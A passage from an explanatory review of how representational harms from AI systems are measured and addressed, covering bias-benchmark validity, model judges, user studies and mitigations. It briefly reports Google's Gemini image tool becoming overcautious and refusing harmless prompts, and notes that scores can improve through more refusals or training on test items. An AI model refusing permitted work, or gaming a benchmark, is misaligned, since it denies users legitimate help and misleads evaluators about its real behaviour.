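where "reinforcing" is 1 for a stereotype-reinforcing error and 0 for a neutral one. So a is the average rating of neutral errors, and b is how much higher the average is for reinforcing errors. For women, b was 1.06. If they gave neutral errors an average of 2, they gave reinforcing errors an average of 3.06. The coefficient alone does not show whether people found the errors mildly or extremely harmful, because it leaves out a.

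The 95% confidence interval for women runs from 0.64 to 1.47. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This does not mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 0.64 and 1.47. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, mistakes like this are common even among people with advanced statistical training.

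For men, b was 0.18, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.59. That range includes both no effect and an effect of half a point, so the result does not show that men were indifferent. The women's coefficient was 0.88 higher. An interval for this difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.3 to 1.5, which is good evidence that the women reacted more strongly.

The draft reports that women rated errors reinforcing stereotypes about men about as harmful as those reinforcing stereotypes about women (1.05 and 1.06 points above neutral errors), so being stereotyped themselves may not fully explain why women minded the errors. A stereotype about men and baseball may bother a woman because it implies that baseball is not for her, but she may also be using the scale to express disapproval. Participants gave very similar ratings when the team asked about harm to society instead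 of personal harm, which suggests that many did not separate the two.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcing errors cause experiential harm but not pragmatic harm. The two tests were too different to support this contrast. In the test of beliefs, people looked at a page and had to notice that the wrong results were all women. In the test of feelings, the researchers pointed the errors out, as a news story might. People who don't notice the errors are unlikely to be upset by them, so the second test does not show how much distress the search page itself would cause.

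### Lipstick on a man

The team repeated the ratings with 300 people, again half of them women, using 40 stereotypical and 20 neutral objects from Open Images. This time they asked how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed each error made people feel, with words taken from the PANAS. The table shows differences in points on the 0 to 9 scale, with 95% intervals. The middle row comes from the draft.

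| Comparison | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing minus neutral | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.79) | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.45) |
| Violating minus neutral | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53) | 0.67 (0.56 to 0.78) |
| Reinforcing minus violating | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.38) | −0.34 (−0.46 to −0.22) |

Men now found reinforcing errors worse than neutral ones. This doesn't contradict the smaller study, whose interval for men included 0.33. But men minded errors that violated a stereotype more than errors that reinforced one, and the reverse was true for women. Across all participants, the difference between reinforcing and violating errors was only −0.04, so a team that published just the average would have reported that the gender involved in an error makes no difference.

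Wang and colleagues then separated the 13 objects that people wear, such as lipstick, handbags and ties, from the other 27. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The figures below are for reinforcing minus violating errors, so a negative number means people found the violating error worse.

| Objects | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not worn | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Worn | −0.20 | −0.97 |

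The second row combines two published coefficients, the difference for objects that people do not wear and the interaction (the amount by which wearing changes that difference). For women, this gives 0.49 − 0.69 = −0.20, and for men, −0.03 − 0.94 = −0.97. Wearable objects account for nearly all of the men's preference, since men showed almost no preference about which way the error went for objects such as trucks or wine glasses.

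The researchers suggest two explanations. One is precarious manhood, the theory that men have to keep proving their masculinity and feel anxious when something threatens it. The other is transphobia, which here means a dislike of seeing someone whose clothes or make-up do not match their apparent gender.

Precarious manhood doesn't readily explain all the results. According to the draft, women also found feminine items worse on a man than on a woman. Psychologists generally regard womanhood as less easily threatened than manhood, as *A Recipe for Disaster?* notes, and a man wearing lipstick has no bearing on a woman's femininity. Men also found masculine clothes worse on a woman than on a man, though this rests on only four items. A general discomfort with people who break the rules about gender and dress would explain all of this better.

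A more mundane possibility is that a lipstick label on a man's photo looks like a more stupid mistake. The team combined the four feelings into one score, so we can't tell whether men felt ashamed or merely irritated with the software. Separate scores would help distinguish these reactions.

### Who decides which reports to discount?

In the draft, the team argues that researchers should believe people who say that something harms them, but qualifies this because of the results for clothing. This is why the team concludes, as quoted earlier, that harm cannot be the sole guide. In the final version, the team is more cautious but still writes that if the reactions to feminine items on men come from precarious manhood or transphobia, "we should down weight these concerns".

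Both versions appeal to two ideas from philosophy. Epistemic injustice includes disbelieving people because of prejudice against their group, and standpoint epistemology holds that members of oppressed groups are often well placed to understand their oppression. These are good reasons to take women's reports of sexism seriously, but weaker reasons to set aside other people's reports, since a man can also be right about what upsets him.

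The argument also depends on why people gave their ratings, but the researchers did not ask participants about their beliefs. A man whose classmates bullied him for looking feminine might feel ashamed when his phone finds lipstick in his picture, without being hostile towards trans people. The survey platform recorded only "male" or "female", so the results do not show how non-binary people felt about these errors.

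Ignoring men's ratings would not solve the problem, because women also rate wearable items as slightly worse when the error violates the stereotype (−0.20). To reverse that ranking, a developer would have to discount many women's reports too. The reason for discounting a report therefore has to be the attitude behind it, and a person's gender is a poor guide to that.

Researchers can collect better evidence about attitudes. *PluriHarms* (2026) recorded raters' psychological traits as well as their demographics, and found that combinations of these traits and a prompt's content helped predict how harmful people thought the prompt was. A team could similarly ask raters about their attitudes to gender and see whether these explain the lipstick ratings. That would show which reports are associated with intolerance, but someone would still have to decide what to do about those reports.

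A report can also express both intolerance and real suffering. *Guy Talk, Precarious Masculinity, and Men’s Sexual Health* describes research in which threats to masculinity led to shame, distress and self-harm in men, as well as hostility towards gay and trans people. Giving such a report no weight ignores the distress. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of bias in language models, holds that how acceptable it is to harm someone should not depend on their gender. A team can respect that principle and still discount some reports, as long as it applies the same test to everyone's.

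The rater who settles disputed cases can change the result a great deal. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests how language models treat disability, annotators agreed about 382 answers and judged 17.5% of them harmful. Another rater then settled 143 disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The overall rate would have been about 13% if that rater had called every disputed case safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful.

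One answer is to let members of the group portrayed decide. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends this for hateful posts, but warns that reading abuse about one's own group is a psychological burden. Group members would not always give higher ratings of harm. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. Members of a group also disagree with one another, which *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) gives as a reason not to rely on a simple division between insiders and outsiders.

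For lipstick on a man, that group could be men, men who wear make-up, or trans women whom the software has mislabelled as men, and these groups may want different things. A rule that works for gender may also fail for other identities. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that portraying Asian people as good at mathematics does harm that the same portrayal of women does not.

In practice the developer usually chooses the weights, so it should at least publish each group's unweighted ratings alongside any weighted score and explain its choice. It should also consider how acting on a complaint could harm other people. If it stopped the software from finding lipstick in pictures of men, men who wear lipstick could no longer find their own photographs by searching for it. Making the software better at recognising lipstick on anyone would mean fewer mistakes for the men who complained,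 and nobody would have to judge their motives.

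## Checking whether a measurement is valid and usable

A team can ask the right people and still measure something other than the harm it set out to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts checks from the social sciences for finding such mistakes. These cover reliability, meaning that repeating a measurement gives a similar result, and several kinds of validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so passing every check makes a measurement more credible but doesn't prove it right.

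Researchers who build tests for language models often don't check whether those tests are valid. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, on topics from reasoning to code. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

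### Content validity

A measurement has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. It fails if someone who knows the harm well can point to a clear case it misses or to cases it counts by mistake. Jacobs and Wallach add that the parts of the measurement must fit together sensibly. For example, if a company scored its tutoring chatbot by counting stereotyping comments, ten mild clichés about girls and mathematics would count as ten times worse than one vicious remark.

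*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examines four benchmarks made of paired sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. One CrowS-Pairs item, quoted in *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis et al., 2024), pairs "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" with a version that replaces "trailer parks" with "mansions". Comparing a model's probabilities for the two versions works only if the sentence expresses a stereotype that people really hold and only the group changes between versions.

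Many items do not meet these conditions. According to Truong and colleagues, who summarise the critique, some have typos or missing words, some change several things at once, and others compare groups or attributes that do not belong together. An item can also test an association that doesn't reinforce a social hierarchy, such as the one between Norwegians and salmon.

Faulty items can make a model look less biased than it is. CrowS-Pairs counts a model as unbiased if it prefers the stereotypical sentence half the time. Suppose a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in 80% of the sound items, but 40% of all items are meaningless and it chooses between the two sentences in those at random. Its score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, which is closer to the ideal of 50% than the 80% it scores on the sound items alone.

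### Convergent and discriminant validity

Convergent validity means that a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same thing. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this for misgendering, which includes referring to someone with the wrong pronoun. One common method states a person's pronouns, gives the model a sentence with a gap, and checks which pronoun the model assigns the highest probability. Another lets the model continue a text and checks the first pronoun it writes. The paper converted three datasets to allow both methods to be used on the same cases.

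Across six models, the methods conflicted in 20.2% of cases. Agreement of about 80% is not necessarily adequate, because two unrelated methods would reach it by chance if each found the right pronoun 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). For one dataset, the team calculated 23 correlations between the methods, each for one model and one pronoun. All were between −0.05 and 0.18, so a model's result on one method barely predicted its result on the other.

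The conflict does not show which method is wrong, and both may be. People who read 2,400 of the generated texts found problems that the automatic methods are not designed to detect, such as avoiding pronouns altogether or adding unnecessary gendered words. Agreement can also mislead, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measurement with another that has the same flaw gives a false sense of security. For example, two benchmarks that both borrowed items from StereoSet might agree only because they share those items.

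A measurement lacks discriminant validity if it also picks up something unrelated to the harm. A sign of this is a correlation that should not exist, such as a stereotyping score that rises with the length of a chatbot's answers. Truong and colleagues cite research in which toxicity measurements did not account for dialect and cultural context, and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A company that used such a tool to look for demeaning language would partly be measuring which group the speaker belonged to.

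Poor general ability can also distort a score. For example, a model that garbled its answers to a stereotyping test might seem free of stereotypes. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which some models have trouble producing, and they recommend testing such skills separately. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) reports checks of this kind along with its proposed measure of stereotypes in search rankings.

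### Predictive and consequential validity

A measurement has predictive validity if its scores help predict things outside the test that should be related to the harm.

Lum and colleagues tested seven models to see whether three short tests of bias about gender and jobs predict bias in more realistic tasks. One of the short tests uses WinoBias's sentences about pronouns and jobs. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to do various jobs, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased in the writing tasks. Results on one writing task also poorly predicted results on the others.

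With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Its result is still a good reason to test a chatbot on the tasks its users give it.

Newer models show a similar gap. *StereoTales* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. But when 23 recent models wrote stories about characters with one fixed trait, every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that at least half of the raters considered harmful. Twelve models, for instance, disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. These counts do not measure how often users would see the stereotypes, because an association only had to be statistically significant and at least twice as common as usual, which could mean a rise from 1% of stories to 2%.

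Neither study checked whether a model's score predicts how its output affects readers. That test would be more important to anyone who defines representational harm by its effects on people.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe US schools that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, which encouraged the teachers to teach to the test. Developers can similarly train a model on a benchmark until its score improves, without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

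Acting on a measurement can itself cause representational harm. Harvey and colleagues give the example of blocklists, which stop a system from using or accepting certain words. Blocklists are cheap, but they also block people who have reclaimed a slur for their own group, and can erase that group. A company that counted only slurs would record the blocklist as an improvement.

### Reliability

Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model that scored teachers' effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching had probably changed little.

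A team can look for the same fault by running its test twice on an unchanged chatbot. If the two results differ as much as those for the old and new versions, the test cannot show that the new version is better. Sampling alone will cause some difference. If a chatbot stereotypes in 4% of its comments and each run samples 1,000 of them, the results will differ by more than a percentage point about a quarter of the time. The team should also reword its prompts, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. It needs to confirm that nobody updated the chatbot between runs, because an update may change the harm itself.

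### Language models as annotators

Human annotation is slow, so many teams have a language model label outputs instead. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a model judge and a human annotator gave the same label to 711 of 720 responses (98.8%). However, the annotator was one of the paper's authors and knew the study's hypotheses, though not the judge's labels. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports high agreement between people and a model judge. That judge compared texts and verified particular passages, and the researchers had expected agreement because the task needed so little interpretation.

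Judges do less well on some other tasks. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four people labelled 100 stories for several features, including how they allocated status and who the main character was. Two judge models matched the majority label 82% and 86% of the time on status, but only about 70% on the main character. These figures hardly changed over four runs, so a judge can be consistent and still be wrong quite often.

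Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as their judge. It agreed with two of the authors nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and when it labelled 200 responses a second time, 94% of its stereotype labels stayed the same. But GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the seven models they studied, so it graded some of its own answers.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to language-model judges. It distinguishes random rating errors, which tend to cancel out over many outputs, from systematic ones, which remain. *StereoTales* found signs of systematic error when its 23 models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 associations from 1 to 5. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of British raters. The models underrated the harmfulness of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and overrated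 it for gender stereotypes by 0.12.

Models from American, European and Chinese companies all showed this pattern, so combining judges from several companies would probably not remove it. But the differences are small, and a British panel that was about 90% white is an imperfect standard.

Even a modest blind spot can distort comparisons between groups. Imagine a chatbot that stereotypes people by gender in 5% of its answers and by age in another 5%. Its judge detects 90% of the gender stereotypes but only 60% of the age ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers in each case. The reported rates are

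gender: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 5.5%

age: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 4.0%

The chatbot seems to have a bigger problem with gender, although the true rates are equal. If people label a sample of the answers for each kind of stereotype, the team can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For age, this gives (0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 5%.

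The sample has to contain enough stereotyping to test the judge. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of replies to hate speech, found negative agreement coefficients on some scales even though raters mostly agreed, because nearly every reply received the same score. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, has the same weakness. If a person and a judge each flag two of 200 comments, kappa is −0.01 when they choose different comments and 0.49 when they have one in common. It is better to include extra comments that seem likely to contain stereotypes, adjust for this when estimating the judge's errors, and publish the counts as well as kappa.

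### Why practitioners avoid public instruments

The 12 practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed in 2024 knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and tools for measuring representational harm, but no more than two of them used any single one.

The practitioners in Harvey and colleagues' study considered many measurement instruments invalid. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of its examples merely mentioned gender. Others found mislabelled entries or could not tell what an instrument was supposed to measure. Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model may have seen the items in training, in which case a good score shows little. Reliability hardly affected their decisions. Harvey and colleagues suspect that practitioners had usually rejected an instrument for other reasons before considering its reliability.

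Some interviewees had more mundane reasons for not using useful instruments. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports that three people mentioned data licences or security, such as a promise not to send customers' data to outside tools. Two had no time to search for instruments. Four needed specific assurances about quality, which they thought ordinary software testing might provide better. One company, for example, wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, which is hard to extract from a large benchmark.

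Two people also saw less commercial reason to measure representational harm than other harms. Some had colleagues who thought current models were so unlikely to demean anyone that measurement was not worthwhile.

The interviewees were few and may not be typical. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and got one interview. People with complaints may also have been more willing to talk. The interviewers also asked about a prepared list of possible problems, which made those problems more likely to come up.

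Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish the systematised concept behind an instrument, with evidence of its validity and reliability. Designers should also explain what different scores mean, for instance by publishing the range of scores on well-known datasets. They also want instruments built from separate parts that companies can change. A bank could then keep a definition of demeaning language but replace the sample conversations with ones about mortgages. It would have to check validity again, because customers may be demeaned in ways the original designers never considered.

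Publishing test items makes it more likely that developers will train on them. Designers could publish the definition, the guidelines and some examples, and keep the other items private, but then outsiders could not check the private items for faults like those in CrowS-Pairs.

### Measuring harm after release

Once a product is in use, a company can study real users, but it can't control who answers its surveys. The people who reply may not be typical, and Chien and Danks warn that surveys may miss people who have already left. If 10% of a tutoring chatbot's users feel humiliated by it, and they are half as likely as the others to stay, only 5.3% of the remaining users will feel humiliated. The company could get a better estimate by surveying a random sample of users soon after they start and contacting some of those who leave. It could limit survey fatigue by keeping the questions short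 and asking each person only rarely.

The company may not know which of its users are girls. Jacobs and Wallach prefer people's own reports of characteristics such as gender, and think that inferring them is likely to cause harm even when researchers take care. Wrong guesses can also make differences look smaller. If there are equal numbers of girls and boys and the company misclassifies 20% of each, a true difference of 10 percentage points will look like 6. Software that guesses users' gender from their names may also deny them the chance to identify their own gender, which is one of the harms the company should be looking for. A panel of volunteers who state their gender and consent to the study would avoid the need to guess, though volunteers may not be typical.

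Passive measures avoid the problem of who replies. Researchers first have to establish what the behaviour means, though, and Chien and Danks call for more work on this. The tutoring company might record how often pupils choose a harder optional problem after reading its feedback, and treat a fall as a sign of lost confidence. But pupils also avoid hard problems when they are tired or in a hurry.

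The company could test its interpretation by asking a few hundred consenting pupils about their confidence and comparing their answers with their choices. The two should correlate for girls as well as boys, and changing the page layout should not affect the result. The company might learn more by searching pupils' conversations for signs of low self-esteem, but many families would consider that a serious invasion of privacy.

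Tracing a slow change to one product is even harder, because teachers, friends and perhaps other chatbots also influence a girl's interest in physics. Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve this, because girls who are already struggling may use the tutor more. Chien and Danks suggest learning from research on films and online courses, which faces similar difficulties.

The company could also randomly give some users an improved version and keep the others on the current one for several months. Comparing the two groups would reveal a difference between the versions but miss any harm common to both. It would also underestimate the difference if pupils with different versions influenced one another, so assigning whole schools to a version may be better.

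### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use in 2025. They assigned 981 people to nine groups, which combined three ways of chatting (text or one of two kinds of voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A team could adapt this design to study representational harm, which the trial did not cover.

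People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may not have caused the loneliness. A team studying stereotypes should therefore randomly assign which portrayals participants encounter, as in the month-long test of AI companions suggested earlier. Besides collective self-esteem, the team could measure beliefs about the group, and repeat both measures a month after the trial.

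Two versions of the chatbot would be enough. If a team divided 981 people equally between them, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. With nine equal groups, the difference between any two would have to be about 0.38 for the same chance of detection. The team should also record how often participants saw the relevant portrayals, since some may go four weeks without asking about the group. People who find the chatbot upsetting may drop out, so the team should try to survey everyone it assigned, including those who stopped using it. The team should compare the current version with an improved one, because making a chatbot more prejudiced for a month-long trial would be hard to justify.

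### Judging someone else's claim

If a company announces that its new chatbot does 40% less representational harm than the old one, a reader can ask:

1. What did the company count as harm? Fewer stereotyping outputs would not establish that users feel less distress.
2. Do the test items or annotation guidelines fit that definition? Reading 20 examples may be enough to reveal serious faults.
3. Do the prompts resemble what the chatbot's users ask?
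4. Who or what labelled the outputs, and how often did members of the groups portrayed agree with the labels?
5. What were the two rates? A fall from 5% to 3% is a 40% reduction, and so is a fall from 0.05% to 0.03%.
6. Is the difference larger than the difference between two runs on the same version, and does a second method also find it?
7. Could the score have improved for another reason, such as more refusals or training on the test items?
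8. If the claim is about users, whom did the company compare them with, and how many people dropped out?

Truong and colleagues argue that nobody should use an invalid measurement, however reliable or convenient it is. A reader who cannot get answers to the first two questions therefore has no reason to accept the 40%.

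## Choosing what to do about a measured harm

A company that has found a representational harm and trusts its measurement still has to choose a response. A tutoring chatbot that stereotypes girls may need retraining. If the chatbot's comments are fair but pupils feel humiliated by them, the company should first find out why. Chien and Danks propose several responses and discuss when to use them, but do not test any. Experiments by other researchers give some idea of which responses work, though few were designed for this purpose.

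### Removing or rebalancing portrayals

Chien and Danks object to the two most obvious responses to a bad portrayal, which are removing it and adjusting how often each group appears. They argue that removal can backfire, because hidden and inconsistent decisions about what to remove can radicalise people and drive them to more lenient platforms. This argument seems to apply to people whose own posts are removed, and it is less clear that a chatbot would radicalise anyone by declining to tell a demeaning joke.

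They object that rebalancing assumes portrayals cancel out. Suppose most of the criminals in a chatbot's stories are men, and a developer changes the stories so that half are women. Readers may still associate crime with men. The new characters may also be unrealistic, because swapping a name does not reflect how society treats women differently. An auditor who only counted characters would find the stories balanced and miss both problems.

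Rebalancing also doesn't address the harm from "positive" stereotypes. A chatbot that offsets each insult about Asian students with a compliment about their mathematics may have a neutral tone on average, but flattering stereotypes can cause stress and low self-esteem, as mentioned earlier. Chien and Danks add that they can lead people to distance themselves from parts of their identity.

These objections show that a balanced count is not enough, but removing or rebalancing content can still help. A chatbot that stops insulting a group does less harm even if its users remain prejudiced. In the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, inclusive sets of AI-generated faces changed people's estimates.

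### Google's suspended image generator

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) gives the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range would clearly be wrong. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

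Raghavan does not describe the offending pictures, but a US executive order of July 2025 criticises a "major AI model", almost certainly Gemini, for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings (Federal Register, 2025). Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about six months after suspending it (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). The feature was available to paying users first, and it did not allow pictures of children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people (Engadget, *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*).

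Other image generators have had the same problem. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested the effect of adding diversity instructions to prompts for historical scenes. Of the cases about race, 54.7% became more diverse, and 63.8% of those became less accurate. So about 35% of all the cases about race gained diversity and lost accuracy.

A test that used only prompts like "football players" would have missed Gemini's faults. A team that diversifies pictures should also test prompts that name a group, such as Raghavan's "a white veterinarian with a dog", and prompts about history. It should score prompts like "football players" for the range of people shown, prompts that name a group for whether the picture matches the request, and prompts about history for accuracy. It should also count refusals for all three. Raghavan gives no test results, so it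 is unclear how much of this Google had checked before the launch.

### Retraining, screening and withdrawal

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for fixing the system itself. In its experiment, 528 people read job applications and chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that an unbiased system prevents biased choices, but it doesn't show that such a system changes anyone's beliefs, because the hiring was hypothetical and the recommendations were on the screen.

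Retraining a model to reduce a harm can make the product less popular. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. Readers thought the writers who used AI were more opinionated, more competent and from more privileged groups. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. The researchers then trained reward models, which score possible outputs so that a system can favour the better ones. This reduced the distortions people objected to, but users accepted the text less often. A company that judged the change only by how often users accepted suggestions would probably reverse it.

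A retrained model may also improve only on the test that prompted the retraining. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), Bai and colleagues found that most models that passed explicit tests of bias still made stereotyped associations between words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how their test works. For example, a model might be asked to assign career words and family words to men or women. Its score is the share of career words it assigns to men plus the share of family words it assigns to women, minus 1. A model that assigns 80% of career words to men and 70% of family words to women scores 0.5, while a score of 0 means no overall association. Because a model can pass one test and still show stereotypes on another, a developer should test a retrained model on a task that played no part in the retraining.

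Screening means checking each output before the user sees it. It can catch slurs and other harms visible in a single output, but it would not detect that a tutoring chatbot criticises Sally more often than Sam. A company can also block certain queries, though too broad a block may itself erase a group. Chien and Danks mention both measures but give no evidence of how well they protect users' feelings or beliefs.

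The company can also decide not to deploy the system, or withdraw it. Chien and Danks want this decision to rest on measurements of the harm, and they list its scale, public opinion and the public good as possible reasons. Withdrawal makes most sense when a harm is serious and nobody has a fix that works. It can be partial, as when Google suspended only pictures of people. Withdrawing a feature prevents it from causing new harm, but doesn't help people it has already harmed, and other users lose its benefits.

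### Making users notice

Designers usually try to make a chatbot feel effortless to use. Chien and Danks recommend seamful design, which deliberately interrupts this experience so that users notice the system's limits and think about its answers. For instance, after listing famous soccer players, a chatbot could add that its sources cover men's soccer more than women's. Chien and Danks consider this a first step that might lead people to demand better products, though it would not prevent every harm.

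This approach suits harms that depend on users taking an answer at face value. It does not remedy an insult, which can hurt even if the chatbot explains its origin.

The simplest response is to warn users, but the evidence on warnings is mixed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that made biased suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Warning them about its bias before or after they used it did not reduce the effect.

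Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Their participants pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI system that made systematic errors advised them on 60 samples, and then they classified 25 alone. Telling participants that 20% of the advice was wrong made them less likely to follow bad advice or to repeat the system's bias afterwards than telling them that 80% was correct. A general warning also helped. But people who received a warning with the advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

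The results probably differ in part because participants in the medical task could check the advice by looking at the cells. People writing about a social issue can't check what they read this way, and neither can a user who reads a stereotype about a group she has never met. A warning may therefore work better if it gives users something to check the output against, such as official figures on who works in a profession.

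Prompting people to reflect may also help. Wilson and colleagues found that taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates made participants up to 13% more likely to select people who did not fit a stereotype about race and status. The University of Washington (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is a different measure. If participants had chosen such candidates 10% of the time, a 13% relative increase would raise this to only 11.3%. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said she did not want to put all the responsibility on users. The results support her view, since unbiased recommendations did far more than the test to make people's choices equal.

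Showing people a system's bias can also make them trust it less. In an experiment in *GLEaN* (2026), people's average trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13, or about 0.6 standard deviations, after they saw evidence of bias in an image generator. They also strongly supported requiring companies to audit their outputs. This somewhat supports the idea that awareness leads to demands for better products, but lower trust does not necessarily protect people from the stereotypes they see.

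### Several answers instead of one

Chien and Danks also suggest showing several answers to the same question, so that users see minority views and realise the first answer is not the only possible one. This seems best suited to open questions, such as who the greatest players are.

The only direct test here is *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), in which 19 university participants each saw one answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question, one set with similar passages highlighted. The study found no significant differences in trust or in how human the system seemed, but a study this small could easily miss them. In interviews, some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability. That could make a stereotype worse, because ten all-male lists may be more convincing than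 one.

Whether more answers help depends on how much they vary. Suppose a chatbot includes a woman in 10% of its lists of soccer stars, and each list is independent. The chance that at least one of three lists includes a woman is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If 10% of lists include a woman, the chance that at least one of ten lists does is 65%. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 10%. Asking the model for lists that differ in a relevant way, such as one for each era or competition, would be more effective.

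Order also matters. Chien and Danks point out that a page showing 100 male computer scientists followed by 100 women and 100 genderqueer people would probably not give a balanced impression, because most people look only at the first few.

### Counter-narratives and counter-stereotypes

Counter-narratives are stories about the experiences and perspectives of people whom society has oppressed, excluded or silenced. Chien and Danks prefer them to swapping male and female names, because a story can describe a life in depth. They fit best where a group is missing or appears in only one role. Deciding who writes them is difficult, because members of a group may disagree about how to portray it.

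Chien and Danks cite research on counter-narratives in high-school physics as evidence that counter-narratives benefit people's careers. That research is about women's intentions to pursue physics, which may not lead to careers in it. Other results are less encouraging. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which women became less interested in traditionally masculine jobs after reading biographies of people in non-traditional roles, such as a female surgeon. In another study, counter-stereotypical messages increased young women's applications for technical jobs but not young men's applications for healthcare jobs.

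#### Seeming effective and being effective

Kiritchenko and colleagues tested a shorter kind of reply, the counter-stereotype, which directly challenges a stereotype. They randomly assigned 1,247 people in the United States to one of four groups. Everyone read ten short social media-style exchanges written with ChatGPT.

| Group | What people read |
| --- | --- |
| Control | Ten exchanges about neutral topics, such as hiking |
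| Stereotype | Five neutral exchanges, and five in which someone stated a stereotype about women and got a noncommittal reply |
| Broadening universals | The same stereotypes, with replies that anyone can have the trait, whatever their gender |
| Counterfacts | The same stereotypes, with replies that gave facts against them |

Participants then took an implicit association test about gender, careers and family, and said how much they agreed with sexist statements. Those who had read counter-stereotypes also rated how well the replies challenged stereotypes.

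Broadening universals received an average effectiveness rating of 63 out of 100, and counterfacts received 64. Yet neither kind of reply significantly changed association test results or people's stated agreement with stereotypes. A company that asked its users whether such replies work would have been misled.

The experiment could still have missed a small effect. If the groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two of them. The stereotypes also caused no measurable harm in the group that read them without a challenge, so the replies could only have reduced the bias that people already had.

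Some of the replies were also poor. ChatGPT answered the claim that women are bad at science by objecting to a stereotype about "all individuals who struggle with science", which barely addresses the claim. Nobody checked whether the counterfacts were true, and a company should do so before using such replies.

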